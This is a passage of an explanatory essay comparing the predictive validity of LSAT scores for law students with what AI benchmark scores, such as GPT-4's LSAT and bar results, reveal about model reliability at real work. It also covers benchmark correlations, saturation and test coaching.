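The ratings may also have been biased. The lawyers chose who would rate them, and colleagues may give high marks to people they like, or may not see enough of someone's legal analysis to judge it. If so, the ratings would reflect personality more than legal skill, and LSAT scores might predict the quality of a lawyer's reasoning better than the correlation of 0.15 suggests. A fairer test would give many lawyers the same realistic case and have experts mark the work without knowing who wrote it. Without such results, LSAT scores are still useful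 for predicting exam performance, but it is unproven whether they predict competence in practice.

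## What changes when the test taker is an AI system

OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 163 on the LSAT, at about the 88th percentile, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It also scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use, at about the 90th percentile. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-3.5, had scored 149 on the LSAT (about the 40th percentile) and 213 on the bar exam (about the 10th). Law schools have decades of evidence about how people with these LSAT scores perform in their courses, but they have no such evidence about language models.

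### Why the human correlation doesn't transfer

A validity coefficient, the correlation between test scores and a later outcome, is specific to a group of test takers and a use of their scores. Even among people, the LSAT's coefficient varies by school, by whether it is calculated for students or applicants, and by whether the outcome is grades or ratings of lawyers' work.

The formula from the earlier example of five students would also produce a prediction for an AI model. It predicts a first-year average of 3.0 at an LSAT score of 156 and adds 0.06 per point, so a score of 163 gives 3.42. But the formula only describes the grades that tend to go with a score among people like those students. Someone who reasons well enough to score 163 can usually also follow a long case, remember last week's class and write a coherent answer. Nobody has shown that these skills go together in the same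 way in language models.

Psychometricians call the property that would justify comparing scores across groups measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition. If *X* is the answer to a test question, *ξ* the quality the test is meant to measure and *g* the group, then for every level *y* of that quality:

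*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

For a test to work the same way in two groups, test takers with the same level of the quality it measures must have the same chance of giving each answer. Researchers usually check this by estimating how strongly each question depends on that quality in each group. Without this check, giving a human test to a model may be like attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, an analogy from Sühr and colleagues. The monitor would display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot was dead. Their main evidence comes from personality questionnaires, so it shows that researchers need to check whether the LSAT measures the same thing in models, but it doesn't prove that the LSAT measures something different.

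GPT-4's bar exam result also shows how much a score's meaning depends on the comparison group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) found no documentation for OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile, but a similar figure appears in a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most February test takers have already failed the July exam, so they tend to score lower than July test takers. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile in other groups.

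| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone taking the July exam | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th to 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row. The last two rows assume that scores are normally distributed. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been graded, which makes the last column less certain. If that column is roughly right, GPT-4 ranked much higher on multiple-choice questions than on essays when compared with people who had passed. A firm that wanted help with drafting could not see that difference from a percentile for the whole exam.

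Newer models have reached the top of the LSAT scale. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight models on the 77 questions of an exam given in April 2025, after the models' training data ended. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed one, which still converts to the maximum score of 180. Ku cites the correlation studies in calling a 180 "among the most rigorously validated markers of elite human analytic capacity". Those studies are about people, and Ku accepts that models may perform quite differently when writing out legal reasoning.

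A perfect score on 77 questions doesn't establish a very low failure rate even on the LSAT. A system that failed 3.8 percent of LSAT questions would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 77 right. Kimi K2 Thinking missed 2.8 percent of 1,037 older LSAT questions. When Ku changed the wording of the instructions, it got 76 and 74 of the 77 right.

### One system, many copies

The LSAT's correlation coefficient measures how closely differences in scores track differences in law school performance among thousands of people. A law firm buying an AI assistant wants to know how often copies of a single system will fail at the firm's own work. Correlations between benchmark scores and work performance across models can help the firm choose between products, but they don't measure that failure rate.

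Suppose ten models have failure rates between 2 and 4 percent on a firm's tasks. If every failure rate were ten times as high, the correlation between failure rates and benchmark scores would be the same, but the models would fail on 20 to 40 percent of the tasks. If all ten models failed on exactly 1 percent, benchmark scores couldn't help the firm choose a model that fails less often. The firm could then ignore the benchmark and buy the cheapest model.

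Copying also makes errors more alike. Two hundred copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so if one misreads a certain type of clause, the rest may too. They may therefore be less able to catch each other's mistakes than two hundred lawyers, whose weaknesses differ.

The score also depends on how the firm sets up the model. Many current models generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and some let the user turn this off. When Ku turned it off for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the share of the 77 questions the model answered correctly fell from 98.7 to 90.9 percent. A firm that turns off the reasoning to save money can't rely on a score achieved with it on. Sühr and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed whether to treat a model as an individual or a population. For a buyer, it makes most sense to test the model, its settings, its instructions and its tools together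 as a single product.

A model's average score also depends on the mix of tasks. The benchmark MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that got 95 percent of the law questions and 60 percent of the chemistry questions right would average 90 percent across the two subjects. If a laboratory's work had the opposite mix, the same model would average 65 percent there, even with the same accuracy in each subject.

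### Two systems that score 95 percent

Even with the right tasks in the right proportions, an average score leaves out how failures are distributed. Suppose an assistant completes each step of a job correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it completes 20 steps without an error is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

To complete the whole job 95 percent of the time, it would need to get each step right about 99.7 percent of the time. (An assistant that notices and fixes its own mistakes would do better than this calculation suggests.)

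Another assistant might always fail on 5 percent of tasks and never fail on the rest. It would also score 95 percent, but if it succeeded at a task once, it would succeed every time it repeated that task.

| Result | Independent errors | Same tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|
| One try at a random task succeeds | 95% | 95% |
| All 20 tries at one random task succeed | 36% | 95% |
| At least one of 4 tries at one random task succeeds | Over 99.99% | 95% |
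| One try at each of 20 random tasks succeeds every time | 36% | 36% |

The two assistants need different safeguards. If an assistant's errors are independent from run to run, the firm can run a task several times and compare the answers. If the assistant always fails the same tasks, its repeated answers will agree and still be wrong, so the firm has to identify those tasks and give them to someone else. A benchmark that runs each task once can't distinguish between the two cases.

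### What repeated runs have found

Real systems fall between these extremes. Ku collected five answers from each model to each of the 1,037 older LSAT questions and checked whether using the most common answer improved accuracy. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on 28 questions, and using the most common answer corrected 18 of them without introducing new errors. For DeepSeek-R1, the same method corrected 9 of 30 errors and introduced 2 new ones. By these counts, most of GPT-5's errors were not the same all five times, although Ku describes the leading models' errors as typically being so.

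*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to measure consistency on tasks that most people find easy. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. The 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly on 18 models.

The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants in a group, they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Given several chances, all five could succeed in every group, so they were capable but inconsistent. But the failures clustered by type of task. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual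 perception than with text.

The researchers wrote new questions but kept one as the basis for a group only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries and a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This selection makes the benchmark good at exposing inconsistency, but it also means that the 86 percent doesn't estimate how often these models succeed at everyday work, and that the benchmark can't be used to estimate how common inconsistency is. A firm would need to repeat the exercise with tasks from its own work.

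Different models can also fail at the same tasks. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another benchmark of visual perception, eight models each tried 2,876 questions three times. All eight failed all three times on 461 of them, or 16 percent. If each answer had an independent 50 percent chance of being wrong, all 24 answers to a question would be wrong about once in 17 million questions. Every model always failed 62 percent of the counting questions. A firm that used a second model to check the first would gain little on such tasks. The 16 percent doesn't include results from GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that the researchers added later.

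The size of an error matters too, but most benchmarks record only whether an answer is right or wrong. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 the same assignment 20 times. The assignment, taken from a 2016 competition for statisticians, was to write a program that estimates the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. Three of the programs didn't run. Eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranked human entries. Five others had typical errors ranging from 3 standard deviations of the outcome to more than 200 billion. Statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

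A user would notice a program that crashed, and probably an estimate in the billions, but might miss a moderate error. The study tested only one model, and newer ones have since surpassed it, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current systems. Its method of running the assignment repeatedly is still useful, because a single run could have produced either a respectable analysis or a disastrous one.

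### From a score to a use

If a single coefficient can't justify using a system, a buyer needs another way to get from a test score to a decision, and educational testing has a well-developed one. Shepard (2016) explains in *Evaluating test validity* that the profession's standards define validity as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this approach to machine learning. They write the reasoning as *M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*, where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is a set of assumptions and *I* is the conclusion a researcher wants to draw. The researcher states the conclusion, lists the assumptions it requires, collects evidence for and against each, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

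Suppose a law firm wants an AI product to check the citations in draft motions. The product scored 96 percent on a benchmark of 500 citations, and the firm wants to conclude that it can rely on the product with a lawyer's normal review.

| Assumption | Evidence the firm could look for |
|---|---|
| The training data didn't include the benchmark's answers | Results on questions written after training ended |
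| The score would be similar on other citations of the same kind | The margin of error, about 1.7 percentage points for 500 randomly chosen citations |
| The firm's citations resemble those in the benchmark | Results on citations from last year's filings |
| The assistant checks citations without a reminder | Drafting requests that don't mention checking |
| Lawyers will catch most of the remaining errors | A trial in which lawyers review drafts containing known errors |

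The benchmark score bears directly on only the second assumption. If the firm found a difference that the overall score doesn't show, such as the assistant being right about 96 percent of federal cases but only 85 percent of unpublished state decisions, it could limit the product to federal cases.

Some theorists hold that validity is a property of a test or its results rather than of an interpretation. In their view, a test is valid if the quality it is meant to measure causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider the two views compatible. Even if reasoning ability caused a model's high LSAT score, the firm would still need to know how often the model misquotes a case.

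A chain of assumptions takes work to test and doesn't produce one number for comparing products. A vendor could also write a persuasive chain with little evidence behind it, so the buyer should look for evidence against each assumption as well as for it. If one assumption fails, the argument fails, even if the evidence for the others is strong.

### Predicting success on individual tasks

Researchers can also try to predict which tasks a system will fail. An average score can't do this, because it gives every task the same chance of success. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) defined 18 scales for rating what a task demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and the ability to identify relevant information. Ratings run from 0, which means the task doesn't require the ability, to 5 or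 above. They used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, including the LSAT.

The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. For each ability, they estimated the level of demand at which each model succeeds half the time. Suppose a model's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task's demand on the second scale is 4 and the model's level is only 2. A buyer can see both the prediction and the likely reason for the failure.

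Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model on each system's successes and failures, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. To test it, they paired a task the system had solved with one it had failed and checked which had the higher predicted chance of success. Averaged over the 15 systems, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the solved task ranked higher in 84 of 100 pairs. The figure was 81 for types of task that the statistical model hadn't seen and 75 for entirely new benchmarks. Predicting from average accuracy alone gives 50, the same as a coin toss.

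These figures can't be compared directly with the 62 in 100 pairs that LSAT scores order correctly, because each LSAT pair is two students, while each pair here is two tasks given to one system. So the figures don't show that AI tests predict better than the LSAT does.

The predicted chances were also accurate on average. They typically differed from actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A firm could use such predictions to send risky tasks to a person, but it couldn't treat a high predicted chance as a guarantee, because a quarter of pairs were in the wrong order on new benchmarks. A predictor also needs examples of failure to learn from, and Zhou and colleagues had too few very hard questions to challenge even the most accurate of the 15 systems, OpenAI's o1, which current models have far surpassed.

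### What a buyer can test that a law school can't

A buyer of AI is better placed than an admissions office in several ways. A law school can't put applicants through first-year exams before deciding whom to admit, but a firm can give a model last year's work, for which it already knows the right answers, and see the results within days. The firm can also test every product it is considering, so it would have results even for the products it rejects, whereas LSAC has to estimate how rejected applicants would have done.

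A tester can also give an AI system the same questions again with one thing changed. Ku shuffled the order of the answer choices on the 1,037 older questions, and GPT-5 went from right to wrong or wrong to right on only five of them. This is good evidence that its score didn't depend on the position of the answer. Nobody could run the same experiment on a human applicant, who would remember the questions.

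Testing on the actual job can put a direct limit on the failure rate. If a system succeeds on *n* randomly chosen tasks without a failure, the firm can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent once:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ 299

This requires 299 different tasks, because repeating one task 299 times wouldn't reveal others that the system always fails. The tasks also have to represent future work, someone has to grade them correctly, and the system has to behave in use as it did in the test. The firm would need to test again whenever the developer updated the model. A hospital might want a dangerous error to occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and the same calculation would then require about 30,000 tasks without a failure. The model could probably run them in a few days, but finding that many realistic cases and checking the answers would take much longer.

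## Correlations between benchmarks across many models

A firm that plans to test AI products on its own work may first use published benchmark scores to draw up a shortlist. The shortlist is only useful if those scores predict how the models will do elsewhere. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by correlating models' scores on one benchmark with their scores on another, much as LSAC correlates students' LSAT scores with their law school grades.

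Benchmarks use different scales, so researchers usually calculate a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. Suppose five models finish first to fifth on a coding benchmark, and the same models finish second, first, third, fifth and fourth on a mathematics benchmark. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 4. With five models, the rank correlation is:

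1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.80

In the largest recent study of leading models, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, roughly twice the LSAT's correlation with first-year grades.

### One leading factor in twelve benchmarks

That figure comes from *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which analysed a leaderboard from the testing company Artificial Analysis as it appeared on 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model with particular settings, such as how long it reasons before it answers. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

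Eight of the benchmarks cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, reasoning over long documents and following instructions. The other four, which Zhu calls economic, imitate paid work. In GDPval, for example, judges compare the work that models produce for professional assignments, and in τ³-Banking a model has to carry out customers' requests within a bank's rules. All 66 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the academic ones almost as strongly as with each other.

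Zhu also calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted average of the 12 scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. It accounted for 79.4 percent of the total variance. This is largely the same finding as the 0.79 in another form. If every pair of benchmarks had a correlation of exactly 0.79, the first component would account for:

(1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12 ≈ 0.81

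The 79.4 percent therefore isn't comparable to the LSAT's 14 percent. It measures how well a summary of 12 scores reproduces those same scores, and the calculation includes no later outcome.

Zhu mainly asked whether the economic benchmarks measure anything that the others miss, and two tests gave different results. The first, a factor analysis, looked for hidden qualities (factors) that would explain why scores rise and fall together. Zhu had decided in advance to count a factor only if it explained more variance than random data of the same size would produce. One factor passed easily and the next fell well short, so the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own.

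For the second test, Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77 percent of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors explained 81 percent. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared only with linear methods, which were the most accurate, and the average did better with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks better than the average did, so the information they add isn't specific to paid work. Because the predictors always included three economic benchmarks, the test doesn't measure how well academic scores alone would predict economic ones.

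Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, found a similar result with a larger but less complete set of scores. They collected developer-reported scores for 354 configurations on 148 benchmarks, with about nine-tenths of the possible scores missing. They combined the available scores into an overall ranking and compared it with the rankings on benchmarks they had left out. The average rank correlation was between 0.80 and 0.84, depending on which models they included.

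### Newer models and larger models

Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary, because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, AI benchmark scores correlate partly because newer models tend to score higher on everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variance in the leading factor.

Suppose release date explains half the variance in each of two benchmarks, so that it has a correlation of √0.50 with both, and the benchmarks have a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Among models released at the same time, the correlation between the benchmarks would be:

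(0.79 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.58

One benchmark would then explain about 34 percent of the variance in the other, instead of 62 percent.

When Zhu removed the trend over time from the actual scores, the leading factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. With only 96 configurations, this drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24.1 points. The trend reflects newer models' real improvement at many things, but it can't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month. Zhu advises such buyers to compare scores within one release period.

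For older and smaller models, size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, compared the scores of 4,395 downloadable models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzles and language problems. The models ranged from less than 1 billion to more than 140 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The mean rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the mean fell to 0.48.

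Kearns also found a single factor that explained 72 percent of the variance the tasks shared, and argued that it mostly reflected model size. When Kearns included size in the analysis, there were two main factors instead, which explained 41 and 36 percent. But Kearns had also converted the scores to a scale that accounts for lucky guesses and the 100 percent limit. With the conversion alone, the two main factors explained 41 and 37 percent, so the split seems to come from the conversion rather than from including size. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence that size matters.

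### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and each should agree less with a benchmark that measures something else. Psychometricians call these requirements convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

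Capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so a high reasoning score may add little to what a model's knowledge score already shows. Many safety benchmarks failed the first check. Correlations between bias benchmarks, for instance, were often near or below zero, so a good result on one is weak evidence about the others. This doesn't prove that the benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" can cover several unrelated behaviours.

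The bias benchmark BBQ may be closer to a reasoning test. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. Companies often report no other measure of bias when they release new models.

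Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests). Whether two benchmarks shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free text graded by another AI model, predicted their agreement better than whether they shared a subject. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the scoring format, and a buyer can't expect that part to carry over to work that isn't scored the same way.

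### Why 0.79 is not the counterpart of the LSAT's 0.4

The LSAT's correlation of about 0.4 is between test scores and grades from a year of coursework, whereas the studies above correlate scores on one test with scores on another. The equivalent for law students would be the correlation between LSAT and Graduate Record Exam scores, which could be high even if neither exam predicted grades. Henderson found that LSAT scores predict performance on timed exams much better than on papers, which also suggests that correlations are higher when the methods of assessment are similar.

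The models in these studies differ from one another much more than the students at one law school do. Zhu sorted 409 configurations by overall performance and found two groups. The larger group had a median release date of September 2025 and averaged 13.7 on Artificial Analysis's overall index. The smaller group had a median release date of March 2026 and averaged 37.1. Almost any sensible benchmark would score most of the second group above most of the first, which raises every correlation between benchmarks calculated across both groups.

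The formula that corrects LSAT correlations for selection can show how large the effect might be. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.38 with some outcome among a few similar models, and a researcher then adds older and weaker models until the scores are three times as spread out:

(0.38 × 3) / √(1 − 0.38² + 0.38² × 3²) = 1.14 / 1.47 ≈ 0.78

The explained variance rises from 14 to 60 percent, although the benchmark predicts each model's result exactly as accurately as before. Conversely, a correlation of 0.79 across a wide range of models would fall to 0.54 if the spread of scores halved, and to 0.39 if it shrank to a third. The factor of three is only an example, and the formula's assumptions may not hold for models. But a buyer choosing among current leading models is choosing from the narrow group, so the lower figures are more relevant.

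### When the best models are too close to separate

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions were typically off by 4.6 points. Models with similar scores were harder to rank. The predicted order of two models was correct 83.8 percent of the time overall, and 92.1 percent of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart.

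The numbers of pairs behind those two figures allow an estimate for models less than five points apart:

(0.838 × 589,830 − 0.921 × 454,090) / (589,830 − 454,090) ≈ 0.56

For close pairs, the predictions did little better than chance. This is approximate because the calculation treats the published percentages, which are medians across benchmarks, as overall rates. Still, the products on a shortlist often differ by only a few points.

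Scores also bunch together when a benchmark becomes too easy. Lin and Lin give the example of MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems on which many models now score close to 100 percent. Weak models bunch at the other end of the scale on AIME, a harder mathematics competition, where many score close to zero. If the best model scores 96 percent on a 500-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 94 percent, the standard error of the difference is:

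√((0.96 × 0.04 + 0.94 × 0.06) / 500) ≈ 0.014

The gap of 0.02 is about 1.5 standard errors, short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance, so it could easily be chance. A ranking of these five models would be very noisy, which would lower its correlation with any outcome.

Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they examined were saturated, and that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated. Their index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best models in standard errors. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they calculated the standard error using the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, which makes the standard error much larger than usual. In the example above, their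 index would be 0.91, which they class as very high saturation, but with the usual standard error it would be 0.12, which they class as low.

When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the order from least to most saturated hardly changed. The link between saturation and age is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

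A saturated benchmark can still be informative. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if the benchmark is valid, saturation means models have mastered the task.

### How many separate models there are

Large samples of models contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. The 96 configurations with complete scores in Zhu's study came from 89 distinct models. The thousands of models in Kearns's study came from a leaderboard with only 64 underlying designs, and many models on it are adapted from others. Models from the same company may also share training data and methods, and therefore strengths and weaknesses.

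Zeng and Papailiopoulos's 84 models came from 13 developers, with 63 from just five (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek). A correlation of 0.40 among 84 independent models would have a 95 percent interval of about 0.20 to 0.57. If each developer's models were so alike that there were in effect only 13, the interval would be about −0.19 to 0.78. The real uncertainty is somewhere between these, because models from the same developer do differ. Desai and colleagues accounted for the similarity between related models by resampling whole model families when they calculated their intervals.

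Gaps in the data weaken the evidence further. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two factors explain more than 90 percent of the variance among models with complete scores. The largest set they used for this analysis had 13 benchmarks, and only six models had scores on all of them. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so it's less surprising that two factors explain most of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's success in predicting hidden scores is stronger evidence that benchmarks overlap.

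### How rarely developers check their benchmarks

Benchmark developers have no equivalent of the grades that law schools send LSAC, and many publish little evidence of any kind that their benchmarks are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to (its construct validity).

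That standard was easy to meet, because an argument that the design reflected what users want could count as evidence. Only 31.2 percent of the articles compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest couldn't easily tell whether a two-point lead was more than luck. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough. The review stops at 2024, and practice may have improved since.

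Many developers also reuse material that is easy to obtain, such as school exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score wouldn't show how well it handles larger ones. A firm that wanted help with its accounts would need to test the model on larger numbers separately.

### Benchmark scores and user preferences

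User preference is the closest thing to an outside outcome for many models at once. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares this ranking with scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and finds that users don't always prefer the higher-scoring model. That would be true at any correlation below 1, so the finding doesn't show how strong the relationship is.

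*Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an LSAT-style study. It compared 4,364 models' average scores on five benchmarks with their rankings for helpfulness and honesty. Reward models, which are AI systems trained to imitate the preferences of people or another AI, produced the rankings by grading each model's answers to a separate set of prompts. No users were involved. The table gives the rank correlations for the larger models.

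| Preference and reward model | Plain average, 30 billion parameters or more | Plain average, 70 billion or more | Reweighted questions, 70 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, ArmoRM | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness, GPT2 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Honesty, ArmoRM | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Honesty, DPA | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.66 |

Among models with at least 70 billion parameters, the plain average explained at most 4 percent of the variance in rank. Three of the four correlations were clearly higher when models with 30 to 70 billion parameters were included, as expected with a wider range. The margins of error are large, at least 0.16 for the largest models.

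For the last column, Gutierrez and colleagues weighted each question using smaller models' results, then ranked the larger models. The correlations rose a great deal. The benchmark questions therefore contained information about the preferences, but little of it showed up in the plain average that leaderboards commonly report. Law schools do something similar when they fit an admission formula to their own students. But the weights reflect what a particular reward model rewards, and the two reward models for helpfulness gave quite different results.

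Benchmarks that resemble the intended use have correlated much more strongly with people's votes. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) compares benchmark scores with people's rankings of models that answered in Basque. Basque benchmarks had an average rank correlation above 0.80 with these rankings, and several of the best predictors were written in Basque rather than translated from English. Spanish benchmarks had no correlation on average. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite MixEval, a benchmark built to match the questions people type into search engines, which had a correlation of 0.96 with Chatbot Arena. Both results support choosing benchmarks that resemble the work, though testing a wide range of models could also have raised these correlations.

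A ranking based on many people's votes may not suit any one of them. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) calculates separate rankings for 115 active Chatbot Arena users and compares each with the overall ranking. The average rank correlation was 0.43 with one standard method of turning votes into rankings and 0.04 with another. A gap this large suggests that much of the disagreement is noise from each person having cast few votes, so the 0.04 is weak evidence that users' tastes differ that much.

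Preference is also an incomplete measure of performance, because someone may vote for a confident, well-written legal answer without checking whether the cases it cites exist.

These correlations range from about 0.04 to 0.96, depending on the benchmarks, the models and whose preferences the researchers used. They describe different outcomes in different groups of models, so neither a single correlation nor their average measures how well benchmark scores predict performance in use in general.

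## Experiments with hidden tasks and with training towards the test

Customers compare benchmark scores, so AI developers have a reason to raise them even when this doesn't make their models better at real work. Law school applicants have a similar reason to raise their LSAT scores. Studies of exam coaching suggest that it adds a few points and does little to reduce how well scores predict performance. But developers can raise benchmark scores in ways that aren't open to applicants, and how much this weakens prediction depends largely on how much the practice varies among developers.

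### Practice and repeat testing

Kelly and Morgan (2026), in *LSAT Performance with Regional, Gender, Racial/Ethnic, Repeater, and Accommodation Breakdowns*, report that in the 2024–25 testing year, people scored an average of 2.39 points higher on their second LSAT attempt than on their first, and those who took it a third time gained another 2.03 points on average. Scores have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so the gain on the second attempt is about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most individual changes fell between a loss of 10 points and a gain of 15.

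The gains were similar a decade earlier, at 2.6 and 2.3 points, according to LSAC's *The Performance of Repeat Test Takers on the Law School Admission Test*. These gains don't measure how much people learned between attempts, because someone who had an unlucky day is more likely to retake the test and would tend to score higher the next time even without studying.

*LSAT Takers and Khan Academy Preparation* (Dustman, Camilli and Gallagher, 2021) compared people who had spent different amounts of time on a free online course. Those who practised for 47 hours scored 4.3 points higher than those who practised for 26 minutes, after the researchers adjusted for college grades, age and low family income. Eleven hours of practice was associated with an advantage of 2.9 points, so the benefit per hour seems to shrink. However, the researchers modelled scores using the logarithm of practice time,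 which builds in that pattern. They also didn't assign people to practise, so those who practised for 47 hours may have been more determined from the start.

Intensive courses may raise scores more. Mackey, Whitaker and Bunge (2012), in *Experience-dependent plasticity in white matter microstructure*, followed students through a 100-hour LSAT course while studying changes in their brains. Scores rose by nine points between the first and fourth practice tests. Only 16 students had results from all four tests, and the study reports no practice scores for people who didn't take the course.

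Some of what people learn seems to be reasoning rather than exam technique. Guerra-Carrillo and Bunge (2018), in *Eye gaze patterns reveal how reasoning skills improve with experience*, tested people before and after an online course in the LSAT's logic games. Their combined score on four picture-based reasoning tests, which looked nothing like the course material, rose by about 22 percent. People who took a reading comprehension course instead didn't improve on these tests, and neither group improved on tests of working memory, planning or attention.

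Teaching the skill can also raise the score. In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, students who spent a semester learning to draw diagrams of arguments answered 2.6 more LSAT questions correctly than before, compared with 0.5 more in a control group.

The LSAT's design limits what else preparation can do. Candidates can practise on thousands of old questions, but LSAC keeps writing new ones, so even someone who has memorised every published answer has to work out the answers to the new questions. LSAC also adjusts scores for small differences in difficulty between versions of the exam.

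### Whether coaching harms prediction

Allalouf and Ben Shakhar (1998) tested this directly in an experiment in Israel, reported in *The Effect of Coaching on the Predictive Validity of Scholastic Aptitude Tests*. They randomly assigned 366 students either to take a coaching course of about 40 hours or to wait. Both groups took the country's university entrance test twice, about six weeks apart, and the coached group took the course in between. Coaching raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

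The researchers then correlated the scores with averages on national school-leaving exams for the 274 students whose averages they could obtain. In the coached group, the correlation was 0.41 before the course and 0.47 after it. In the uncoached group, it was 0.55 on the first test and 0.60 on the second. A single prediction line for everyone explained 25.1 percent of the variance in exam averages, and separate lines for the two groups explained 25.6 percent, so mixing coached and uncoached students barely weakened the prediction.

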